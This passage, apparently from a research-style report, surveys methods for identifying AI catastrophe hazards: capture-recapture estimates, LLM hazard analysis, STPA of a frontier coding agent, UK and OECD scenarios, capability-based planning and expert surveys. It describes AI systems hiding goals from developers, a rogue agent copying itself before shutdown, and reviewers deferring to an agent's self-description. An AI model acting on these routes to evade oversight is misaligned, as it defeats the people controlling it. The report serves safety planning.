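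The teams also disagreed about serious risks. The HFMEA team gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to investigate further. None of the 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all, including recording the wrong dose and losing track of patients who miss appointments.

The study was small, and the teams differed in members and time as well as method, so we can't tell which difference caused the mismatch. But whatever the cause, a different team would probably have produced a different list, which is a problem for a planner who commissions only one analysis.

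The mismatch may be smaller for end states than for risks. One of the SWIFT team's three most important risks was "failure or delay in referral". The HFMEA list had no good match for it but included several similar, narrower risks. Both teams had found ways for a patient to go without treatment but described them differently. Potts and colleagues compared only risks, so their figures don't show how closely the teams would have agreed about outcomes.

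### Estimating what both teams missed

Analysts can use the overlap between two lists of hazards to estimate how many hazards are missing from both. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then count how many fish in a second catch carry the mark.

Suppose one team finds 20 hazards in the hospital's coding agent, another finds 15, and five are on both lists. The second team found five of the first team's 20, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all the hazards, its 15 must be a quarter of 60. In general, if the teams find n₁ and n₂ hazards and share m of them, the estimated total is:

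N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 hazards, so the estimate is that another 30 remain.

Potts and colleagues used a slightly corrected version of this formula and counted each partial match as half a match. They estimated, "under certain assumptions", that the clinic had 190 risks in total. The two teams had found about 110 of these.

The result depends heavily on what counts as the same risk. The formula gives about 260 risks if partial matches don't count and about 150 if they count in full. Deciding what matches is also difficult, and the two researchers agreed only moderately when they first compared the lists independently.

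Still, this is more than anyone can learn about the residual category by studying one list. The estimate is a number of hazards, not a probability. The 80 or so risks that neither team found might all be trivial, or one might be the most dangerous in the clinic.

### Blind spots that teams share

The formula assumes that the teams find hazards independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice, some hazards are much easier to find than others.

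Suppose the coding agent has 30 obvious hazards, which each team has a 50% chance of finding, and 100 subtle ones, which each team has a 5% chance of finding. On average, each team finds 15 obvious hazards and five subtle ones. Both teams find about 7.5 of the same obvious hazards and almost none of the same subtle ones, so the formula gives 20 × 20 / 7.75, or about 52, when the true total is 130. The estimate is too low because the overlap is mostly obvious hazards, which makes the teams' lists look more complete than they are.

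Hazards that neither team could have found don't affect the calculation. If there were 40 of these in the earlier example, on top of the 60, the true total would be 100, but the estimate would still be 60 because the lists would still contain 20 and 15 hazards with five in common.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team looks only for broken parts and the other only for bad interactions, they may share just one hazard. Lists of 20 and 15 would then give an estimate of 300, even if the teams had together found nearly everything. But teams with similar training and the same diagram are more likely to share blind spots, which makes the estimate too low.

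This happened in the warfarin clinic. The diagram covered only work that the clinic controlled. Earlier investigations and interviews had strongly indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, such as from a family doctor to the clinic, but both lists largely left these risks out. Neither team mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinic took blood samples. The estimate of 190 can't account for gaps like these.

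Shebl and colleagues measured more directly what separate teams both miss. Two teams from large teaching hospitals had each used FMEA to examine how staff prescribed, gave and monitored the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. According to Potts and colleagues, the teams mapped the process in similar ways but listed few of the same failures. Shebl and colleagues compared the teams' findings with 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had identified the type of failure in 13 of them. Of the other nine, seven involved omitted doses and two involved drug charts that prescribed the wrong route.

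The most commonly reported failure was an omitted dose, which neither team had listed. This suggests that even experts in a process can miss the ordinary ways it goes wrong. The records could also have gaps, because twenty-two incidents is a small sample and staff don't report everything.

### Language models as hazard analysts

A language model can write a list of hazards in seconds, so it could serve as an inexpensive second team. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same diagram of an industrial plant and asked for complete HAZOP worksheets. The worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to one that experts had prepared, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. The most productive model wrote about 34 scenarios per worksheet. At these rates, no more than about 13 of those would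 be valid. The models included GPT-4o and others that developers have since replaced.

More recent models also struggled with a different task. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 real cases from the car industry and set aside 1,000 of them to test nine models, including GPT-5.5. In each case, a car produces driving force that the driver didn't ask for, and the model has to describe what could happen in a given traffic situation. The models were very good at naming the people at risk but much worse at describing how the malfunction would lead to a dangerous event, where the best score was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

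The models then rated each risk under the industry's safety standard. The best result was 0.261 on a measure where 1 is perfect and rare categories count as much as common ones. When the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning, the models more often made the dangerous error of rating cases as needing no special safety measures when experts thought they did. The share of such cases they misrated this way rose from 15% to 41%. Since the researchers supplied the malfunction, this experiment doesn't show whether models can discover hazards.

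Other researchers have reported better results. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, found that models completed individual STPA tasks with high accuracy, though they were testing their own tool. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models* describes tests of ChatGPT on a car's emergency brake and an electricity system. It concludes that ChatGPT may be too unreliable to work alone but could outperform human experts in a carefully designed collaboration. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, also found weaknesses when ChatGPT and Gemini worked alone. Models therefore seem more useful for suggesting possible hazards for people to check than for producing a finished list.

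When engineers consult an AI may matter as much as which AI they use. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that engineers who read an AI's list first will spend most of their time checking its entries and too little looking for what it left out. They may also drop a hazard they found themselves because the AI didn't mention it. The paper assumes that checking would take 60% to 70% of their effort, but this figure comes from a theoretical model, not a measurement. The experiments in which people barely noticed missing branches of a fault tree make the concern plausible. To avoid the problem, engineers and the AI can work separately and combine their lists at the end, or engineers can finish their own list before they consult the AI.

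Working separately also protects the capture-recapture estimate. If the second team in the earlier example had seen the first team's list, the number of shared hazards might rise from 5 to 12. The estimated total would then fall from 60 to 25, although the agent would be no safer. Two teams that never met could have the same problem if both started from the same model's suggestions.

An AI tool used for hazard analysis can introduce hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that carries out STPA. The hazards the paper finds include a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report released with unresolved errors.

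### Hazard analysis of frontier AI

Mylius found in 2025 that the safety frameworks of frontier developers mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards. The effort required may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the reliability of an online service. They found defects, and doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents", though this judgement was made in hindsight and concerns ordinary software failures.

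In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a coding agent working inside a generic frontier developer, which they reconstructed from public documents. They rejected fault trees and FMEA because both trace harm to the failure of individual parts. They rejected HAZOP because it assumes a clear design intention and doesn't suit a system that may work against its controllers. They used STPA and two related methods instead.

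The System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) started from six losses and eight hazards. One hazard is that safeguards no longer match what the model can do. One unsafe control action is a stop command that arrives after the agent has done harm, perhaps because approval took too long or the warning sat in a queue.

The second method treats published safety policies as a design and looks for missing pieces. It found that the policies named someone who could expand the use of a model, but nobody with matching power to restrict it. The method can only find gaps in what companies publish, so such a person may exist inside a company.

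The third method looks for harm that builds up through normal work. For example, reviewers may read the agent's explanation of its code before the code itself, and so check whether the code does what the agent claims instead of judging it for themselves. Over several months, code and tests written by the agent may also become the standard by which reviewers judge its new work. Both can weaken human control even if nothing breaks. The method is poorly suited to an agent that deliberately tries to get past the safeguards, because it assumes that nobody is doing so.

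Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts would plausibly have found different hazards. They also used language models to suggest scenarios, and warn that this may have affected which ones they considered. Like Mylius, they identified a shutdown that comes too late as a danger. But they cite the earlier paper, used the same method on a similar system, and thank Mylius for comments, so this overlap is not agreement between two independent teams.

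They also limited their analysis to the company. The losses they consider include losing control of the developer's own code and infrastructure, but they treat deaths and the loss of human control over the planet as losses to society as a whole, which would need a separate analysis. This kept the work manageable but excluded the end states of most interest to a government.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) identifies the same gap in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case depends on a list of hazardous events, and the paper describes it as unclear which events a frontier developer should include. This claim is based on a reading of the research, not on an experiment testing whether analysts could agree.

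They give the example of an AI system being given a badly specified goal, which could count as a hazardous event whenever it happens, only once the damage reaches billions of dollars, or only if the system is far more capable than people and is deceiving them. They ask who should decide. In their sample safety case, they simply choose two events: a model that can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that hides its real goals from its developers.

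A regulator could find out how much analysts disagree by giving two teams the same AI system and asking each to draw its own diagram and choose its own losses. Comparing the losses would show whether the teams agreed about end states, even if they found different hazards. The teams should include people from outside AI development, since two teams of AI engineers might well leave out the same things.

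## Scenario exercises about advanced AI

Scenario planners start from the world around a system, whereas engineers who look for hazards start from the system itself, such as the hospital's coding agent. The planners describe several ways the world could develop and check how well a plan would work in each, so they don't have to agree on which one will happen.

### From many futures to a few

Planners first choose the uncertainties that matter most to their decision. For each one they define two extremes, such as fast and slow AI progress, then combine the extremes into candidate futures. They throw out combinations that make no sense, write stories about a few of the rest, and test their plan against each one.

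Small grids are easy to work with. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI governance, combines three possible timelines for AGI with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, which gives nine futures. The group thinks people can reason this way with up to about four to six uncertainties. It discusses the researchers Hua and Belfield, whose study of EU competition law had 486 combinations with only five variables. They examined the variables separately instead, which can hide interactions. For example, early AGI might be alarming in general but welcome if AI turns out to be easy to make safe.

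Kilian and colleagues had 14 variables with 15,116,544 possible combinations. They surveyed experts about each variable, then used software to find four scenarios that matched clusters in the answers. Convergence Analysis points out that these scenarios predict the future only as well as the experts do.

Software can also look for combinations that would last. Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) describes a model of global crises with 11 variables and 45 possible states in total, which make 4.05 million combinations for the year 2040. The team judged how strongly each state encourages or discourages the others, and the software added up these influences. A combination is unstable if, for any variable, the influences favour a different state from the one it contains. Only a very small number of combinations are stable enough to persist.

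Suppose the major powers can be in agreement or rivalry, and developers can release models cautiously or hastily. Agreement encourages caution, which makes the agreement easier to keep, while rivalry encourages haste, which makes the rivalry worse. These two combinations are therefore stable. In the other two, relations between the powers and developers' release practices push each other to change.

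The analysts might instead judge that caution encourages rivalry, because a slow leader tempts others to catch up. Rivalry with haste would then be the only stable combination, so changing this one judgement would remove the good future from the list.

This kind of filter is the closest scenario planning comes to listing end states, since it keeps only conditions that could last. But planners should still consider some of the short-lived conditions it removes, because a few months of hasty releases in breach of an agreement could be long enough for a catastrophe.

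### The UK's AI worlds for 2030

UK officials wrote five AI scenarios for the 2023 AI Safety Summit and published them in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). With help from more than 70 experts, they chose five uncertainties and defined two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They compared every outcome with every other and removed the implausible combinations, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

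The office rewrote all five in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) and made the loss of jobs a separate uncertainty. It scores each world from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. The table shows four of the scores:

| World | What happens | Capability | Access | Safety | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2023 set** | | | | | |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Powerful, erratic open-source models cause serious harm | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
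| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Tech firms' narrow systems replace workers, and the public objects | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Many actors run moderately capable systems, and malicious tools spread | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Society relies on very capable systems, one perhaps too general to test fully | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slower than many expected | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
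| **2026 set** | | | | | |
| Slow Burn | Progress slows, and security measures contain most harm | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but open models and misuse spread | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, people stay involved, and allies share safety standards | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI replaces many office workers, and two US companies dominate | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
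| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and hides its goals | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The scores mean slightly different things in the two sets. In 2026, for example, a capability score of 1 still means AI much more capable than today's.

Officials left government policies out of every scenario so that departments could test their own. A health department might, for example, require a person to approve every important decision an AI system makes. In Augmented Growth this could work well, because people stay involved in most tasks. In Transformation Economy, staff override AI less and less. In Take-Off, they nearly always approve recommendations they struggle to understand. The rule could stay in force in all three scenarios but would protect patients only in Augmented Growth. The department could then look for a safeguard that depends less on staff attention, or decide what evidence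 would show that approvals had become a formality.

Testing a plan against a set of scenarios can expose only the failures that occur in those scenarios. The 2023 set had no world with a cooperation score above 3 and deliberately excluded largely benign futures. The 2026 set added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture, but it has no world that, like Knife's Edge, combines the highest capability with good safety. In such a world, extremely capable systems might faithfully obey whoever controls them, which would help a small group trying to seize power. Transformation Economy comes closest, though its AI only matches an average person on most cognitive tasks.

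The number of worlds is a choice as well. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* has four scenarios for the same year.

None of these scenarios is an end state. Take-Off stops in 2030 with a deceptive AI system in control of critical infrastructure, and people could still regain control or lose it for good. In its outlook to 2040, the Government Office for Science says that the system could take extreme measures to keep or gain power, which in the most extreme case could be an existential threat. The office also expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, and gives no probabilities. To list end states, a planner has to extend each scenario and work out where it could finish.

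Government departments have used the 2023 scenarios widely, and the office reports regular demand for them. That suggests officials find them helpful, but it doesn't show that their policies improved.

### Why Convergence Analysis prefers scenarios to forecasts

Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning for existential risk because experts and forecasters have struggled to predict AI. Experts disagree widely, and their answers change with the wording of the question. Forecasters normally start from how often similar events have happened, but humanity has never been through a transition to advanced AI.

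The group still sees a use for forecasts. Planners don't need to know which of the nine futures on the group's grid is most likely if their plan works in all of them. But if the plan works only when AGI is at least 20 years away, it is worth paying forecasters to study when AGI will arrive. Scenario planning can therefore show which disagreements matter to a decision.

To judge whether a plan works, a planner needs some idea of what failure would look like. Planners can start with threat models, which Convergence Analysis sorts into intentional misuse, structural pressures such as arms races, accidents, and AI systems that pursue their own goals. It thinks these four categories probably cover every plausible route to an existential catastrophe, but sees three weaknesses in using threat models to evaluate plans.

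One weakness is that researchers haven't agreed on which threat models are both plausible and existential. A huge cyberattack, for example, could be terrible without directly threatening humanity's future. Another is that smaller disasters can change the existential risk indirectly. AI-generated misinformation might leave a society less able to respond to other threats, while a frightening accident might prompt governments to act in time. A third is that lowering existential risk from AI isn't the only goal. A plan that delays AI might make people safer from AI but deprive them of its help against another existential risk.

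The group also suggests working from "theories of victory", which describe how humanity could avoid an existential catastrophe. It argues that it is easier to design a strategy to reach one outcome than to avoid many. That seems right for organising work, since a team can list the steps towards a goal and see which are missing. But a team can also become attached to one route and stop preparing for its failure. One published theory is that making AI safe will be much easier than expected, which Convergence Analysis describes as more of a hope than a plan. That theory also covers only AI systems that pursue their own goals, so even if it is correct, terrorists could still misuse a perfectly obedient model.

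### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

A computer can test a plan against thousands of simulated futures, far more than the handful of stories people can work through. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed this idea at the research organisation RAND in a 2003 book on long-term policy. In robust decision making, analysts look for a plan that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, instead of the best plan for the most likely one. They also look for conditions shared by the futures in which a plan fails, a step called scenario discovery.

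Suppose a government can switch off rented computers within 12 hours of learning that a rogue AI agent is running on them. As far as it knows, detection could take anywhere from 0 to 48 hours, and the agent could need anywhere from 0 to 96 hours to copy itself somewhere out of reach. The plan fails if detection time plus 12 hours is longer than copying time.

If an analyst spreads 1,000 simulated futures evenly over these ranges, the plan fails in about 375. Copying takes less than 48 hours in 500 of the futures, and these include 96% of the failures, but the plan still succeeds in 28% of those 500. To exclude more of the successes, the analyst can narrow the group to futures in which detection also takes more than 12 hours. The plan fails in 83% of these, but they include only 83% of all the failures. Scenario discovery usually involves this compromise between including every failure and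 excluding successes.

The government now knows to investigate whether an agent could copy itself within two days. It can also compare improvements. Cutting the response time from 12 hours to two would reduce the failures from 375 to about 271. Halving the longest detection time to 24 hours would reduce them to 250, so improving monitoring might be the better investment.

The number of failures depends on the ranges the analyst chose, even though nobody assigned a probability. The 375 failures therefore don't mean that the plan has a 37.5% chance of failing. If the analyst had allowed copying times of up to 192 hours, the same plan would have failed in only about 188 futures. The simulation also leaves out bribery, so it can't show whether the plan would fail if a technician were bribed.

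Robust decision making works best when analysts have a model that can calculate how each future would turn out. Aikman and colleagues had one for euro area banks, but nobody has an equally well-tested model of how a society would cope with advanced AI. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) say in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that testing government capabilities across many futures "has yet to be applied seriously to AI". Their pilot borrows the principles of robust decision making but uses people's ratings instead of a simulation.

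### Rating what a government could do

In capability-based planning, a government asks what it needs to be able to do across many emergencies, which should make it less dependent on guessing the right one. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of influenza, which topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Planners preparing for influenza didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

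The team chose four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyberattacks. Within each class, it varied the scenarios using three yes/no questions. For loss of control, the questions were whether only a few actors had the AI capability, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had begun to improve itself recursively. Questions for the other classes included whether anyone intended the outcome and whether the AI acted without human approval.

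Three yes/no questions give eight scenarios in each class, or 32 in total, although the paper puts the total at 28 in one place and 29 in another. When several published scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose the more severe. Where possible, it also preferred scenarios with a clear trigger or tangible harm. Such crises are easier to plan for, but this preference makes scenarios of gradual disempowerment less likely to be included.

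The team defined each capability as an action and a target, such as containing an AI system's deployment. For every scenario, it asked whether the capability was needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. It also rated, from 1 to 3, how much the capability would help and how much harm using it would cause. The list had 65 critical capabilities, but the team had time to rate only 13, each at most twice.

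A government can then choose among five decision rules. Each rule counts the scenarios in which a capability meets certain conditions:

- No-regret: it helps at least partly, without severe side effects.
- Decisive-only: it changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects.
- Do-no-harm: it helps at least partly and costs only money and effort.
- Load-bearing: it helps at least partly and has no substitute.
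- Worst-case: it is load-bearing in an existential scenario. (Elsewhere the paper gives a version of this rule that also includes global catastrophes.)

A small invented example shows how this works. In each cell, the first number is how much the capability helps and the second is how much harm it does:

| Capability | Rogue agent on rented computers | AI-designed pathogen | Attack on hospital networks | Officials use AI to seize power | No-regret score |
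|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lead agency chosen in advance | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 3 of 4 |
| Joint action with other countries | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Cutting off rented computers | 3, 2 | Not needed | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 1 of 4 |

The no-regret rule ranks the lead agency first without anyone having to estimate the probability of a pathogen or a coup. The decisive-only rule ranks cutting off computers first, because it is the only capability that scores a 3 for help without severe side effects.

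But counting every scenario once gives each a quarter of the weight. If the planners add two more scenarios about rogue agents with the same ratings, the lead agency scores 5 of 6, cutting off computers scores 3 of 6, and joint action scores 2 of 6. Cutting off computers now ranks above joint action, though it is no more useful than before. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of scenarios becomes "the implicit weighting".

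The no-regret rule also fails to penalize harm. The team describes a no-regret capability as one that never backfires, but its formula counts only the scenarios in which the capability does well. In one scenario in the table, officials who want to seize power could do severe harm by cutting off their opponents' computers. That scenario neither raises nor lowers the capability's score. A cautious government could add a rule that rejects, or at least reviews, any capability with a harm score of 3 in any scenario.

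This gap matters most in scenarios about concentration of power. In its rating guide, the team asks what a good-faith government would do, but in some of these scenarios the government may be the danger. Barak warns that restrictions on AI could help an autocrat, and emergency powers could too.

### What the pilot found

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules, but not under the decisive-only rule. Coordination was useful in many crises but rarely enough to stop one. Mobilising institutions met the decisive-only rule's conditions in only 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system's deployment met them in 32%, the highest share for any capability.

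Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if most rules keep producing similar rankings, a government could start preparing before agreeing on its attitude to risk. This would be very useful, but some of the agreement comes from the rules themselves. Four of the five accept any capability that helps at least partly, and the one that requires more produced the different ranking.

The team also found as much variation within a class of threat as between classes, so two loss-of-control scenarios could call for responses as different as those for a loss of control and a cyberattack. If this holds up, a planner who writes one response plan per class will be badly prepared for some scenarios. But the team deliberately chose scenarios that differed as much as possible within each class, so it was likely to find a lot of variation there.

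In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable. If each had an independent 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only about 28% of the time. A government that built six of them might be hardly any safer. Few capabilities were indispensable in the biological scenarios, so partial preparation would probably do more good there.

Governments also seemed less able to improvise against some threats. For loss of control, 62% of the needed responses required preparation, compared with 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks. The team attributes the difference to existing institutions, which can already handle part of a biological or cyber crisis.

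The team found no indispensable capability for one scenario, "Winning the AGI Race". The team may have left the right capability off its list, or an emergency response may be the wrong approach. The second explanation would fit gradual disempowerment.

These results are too preliminary to guide spending. The pilot ranked only 13 of the 65 capabilities on the list, and each received at most two ratings, so one person's opinion could change the order. The raters belonged to the team that built the method, and they were judging responses that no government has tried. The team says that it treats the rankings as tentative and that a full assessment would take thousands of expert judgements.

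The pilot shows that a small group can carry out the procedure and that the results raise useful questions. A second team could test whether the ratings are reliable by rating the same pairs without seeing the first team's scores. It would also have to write its own scenarios to test whether the original ones are a good sample.

### Insurers who cost an invented attack

Mengesha and colleagues rated harm in three broad steps, whereas the US Treasury asks insurers for dollar figures. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a programme that shares the cost of extreme terrorism losses between insurers and the government. According to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), the government can pay only once the industry's insured losses pass $200 million in a year. It then covers 80% of each insurer's losses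 above a deductible, and the programme is capped at $100 billion.

Each year the office collects data from insurers and asks them to estimate the cost of an imaginary attack. It writes a new scenario each time (Federal Register, 2026). In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and blow it up over several data centres in Virginia, and at about the same time they attack a large cloud provider with malware (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). The office specifies where the plane crashes, which kinds of buildings are affected and how long the cloud service takes to return, which is up to a week. Insurers then estimate property damage, economic losses and disability claims, and work out how much they and the government would pay.

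Adding up insurers' answers can reveal a total that no single insurer would see. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses came to more than $240 billion, at least $140 billion above the programme's $100 billion limit.

Carpenter, who also led the work on *Dark Speculation*, and his co-authors want the US government to set up a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. Their case is partly practical. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, and insurers already know how to estimate the cost of blackouts and closed ports, whatever the cause. The government can also compel insurers to take part, and at least 90% of the relevant ones respond. However, small insurers skip the questions about the imaginary attack, according to PolicyRisk's *Insurers, Time to Report Your 2025 Terrorism Coverage Data to Treasury*.

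The proposal accepts that an AI catastrophe could be much larger and less predictable than a terrorist attack, and could set off other catastrophes. It replies that people also considered terrorism uninsurable in the autumn of 2001, and that a trial is the only way to find out whether AI catastrophe can be insured. This is a good argument for trying, given the price. But insurers have no past AI catastrophes to learn from, whereas there had been many terrorist attacks before 2001.

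They also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less emphasis to the least plausible catastrophes. The terrorism exercise wouldn't do this by itself, because insurers use it to estimate what an attack would cost if it happened. An insurer could carefully estimate the losses even from an absurd scenario. To filter out implausible scenarios, insurers running an AI version would also need to estimate how likely each one is, which is harder.

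The exercise would cover only part of a list of end states. At one story a year, it would need 28 years to cover a library the size of the pilot's. It would also miss gradual disempowerment, which might produce no insurance claims.

### How a set of scenarios can mislead

The people who write planning scenarios decide what everyone else prepares for. In the mid-2000s, US officials wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios to work out which capabilities the country needed. They wanted the smallest set of scenarios that would cover the range of responses, and they knowingly left out hazards such as industrial accidents. Twelve of the scenarios were terrorist attacks. *Situation Awareness through Feature Recognition* lists the other three as an influenza pandemic, a major earthquake and a hurricane.

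If planners had applied a no-regret count to this set, a capability that helped only against terrorism could have scored 12 out of 15, while one that helped only in the three natural disasters could have scored at most 3. Planners could have produced this gap without claiming that terrorism was four times as important as natural disasters. Mengesha and colleagues say that the set did skew the list of capabilities towards terrorism, and that it kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

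AI planners could easily repeat this mistake. A team that collects published stories will end up with more of whatever people like to write about. Mengesha and colleagues tried to avoid this by fixing their three questions for each class before they filled in the scenarios. They also reported results separately for each class, so readers could see whether a ranking depended on the mix. They admit that their choice of classes and questions still limits what they could find.

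Planners disagree about whether to use probabilities to correct the mix of scenarios. Under US law, national planning scenarios should reflect the relative risk of all hazards (PolicyRisk, *Title 6, §745*). RAND researchers made a similar proposal to the US Air Force in 2009, asking leaders to judge the probability and harm of different futures to filter a "parade of terribles". Mengesha and colleagues avoid weights because they don't trust anyone's predictions about AI. But giving every scenario equal weight is also a judgement, and the 12 terrorism scenarios show how bad that judgement can be.

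Planners can avoid some of this disagreement by trying several sets of weights. In the invented table, the lead agency does well in every scenario where either of the other capabilities meets the no-regret conditions, so it never ranks below them, whatever probabilities people give the four scenarios. Joint action ranks above cutting off computers if the pathogen and the hospital attack are together more likely than the rogue agent, and below it if they are less likely. The planners can therefore choose a lead agency straight away and argue about probabilities only for the other two.

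## Expert surveys and published lists of AI catastrophes

Two surveys, about five years apart, found that specialists are far from agreeing on which AI scenarios worry them most. Planners who can't agree on how to weight a set of scenarios therefore can't rely on specialists for a short list in rough order of importance.

### The 2021 survey and its "other" option

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, report the answers to a questionnaire they sent in August 2020 to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance. They received 75 replies, a response rate of 56%. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option:

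- **Superintelligence:** a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- **Influence-seeking:** many AI systems accidentally learn to seek influence during training, and fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- **Easy-to-measure goals:** AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
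- **War:** developments in AI turn a war between humans into an existential catastrophe.
- **Misuse:** someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five, and 20% for "other". These figures assume that a catastrophe has happened, so a researcher who put the overall risk at 10% and gave "other" 20% would think an unlisted catastrophe had a 2% chance.

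The residual category therefore came first, with a mean of 25% for "other" compared with 15% to 18% for the named scenarios. Six equal shares would be about 17% each, so people who spread their answers evenly could explain part of this, but not the higher mean for "other". People in the fault-tree experiments gave the catch-all branch too little, a tendency these researchers seem to have resisted. Some of them described the scenarios they had in mind, and most of these had never appeared in public, so a planner who had collected every published scenario in 2020 would have missed them.

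The medians were similar, but the researchers disagreed a lot. Almost all of them (96%) gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less, and 64% did so for three or more. Yet each scenario was given 70% or more by at least one researcher. The average distance from the mean answer was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. If the researchers had split into six equal groups, each completely certain of a different option, the average distance would have been about 28 points. They were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain).

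Clarke and colleagues advise readers to treat the results with caution, mainly because the scenarios weren't fully mutually exclusive. In a reply to a comment, one of them also agreed that a question had combined catastrophes from using too much AI with those from using too little, and that the instructions should have made that clear.

Respondents may also have been influenced by what they had recently read. Almost all the scenarios except superintelligence had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and 69% of respondents said they thought the superintelligence scenario less likely than when they entered the field. The survey was conducted more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so it's better evidence of how specialists disagree than of what they believe now.

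### The 2026 survey of 272 specialists

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a larger and more varied group. The core team, from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 specialists in 37 countries. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

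The experts considered 24 risks over the next five years, rating only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society, such as a global collapse of democracy. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody would add AI-specific safeguards, then assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning reasonable and cost-effective efforts by companies and governments.

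These five risks had the highest average severity without new safeguards:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
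| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The order means very little because the first and fifth risks are 0.05 points apart on a five-point scale, and all the confidence intervals overlap. Thirteen more risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.

The short list also depends on what planners assume about safeguards. With pragmatic mitigations, competitive dynamics and false information drop below 10%, while environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) stay above it. A planner who expects these mitigations would therefore choose a different five risks. But only 34 people claimed expertise in environmental harm, the fewest for any risk, so its place on the list is less certain.

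In a separate question, all the experts could choose up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the panel. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%, so the experts agreed more than chance would predict but were well short of a consensus. Some risks also ranked very differently on the two questions. For example, overreliance on AI was eighth for concern and twentieth for severity.

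The panel agreed more about who would suffer and who should act than about how likely catastrophe was. For example, experts largely agreed that AI users and the general public were highly vulnerable. Their typical estimates of severity were close together, but they gave very different probabilities of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also found more disagreement about risks with no historical record, including AI misalignment and power centralisation. The panel therefore agreed least on the questions where agreement would most help someone planning for catastrophes.

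### How much weight the percentages can bear

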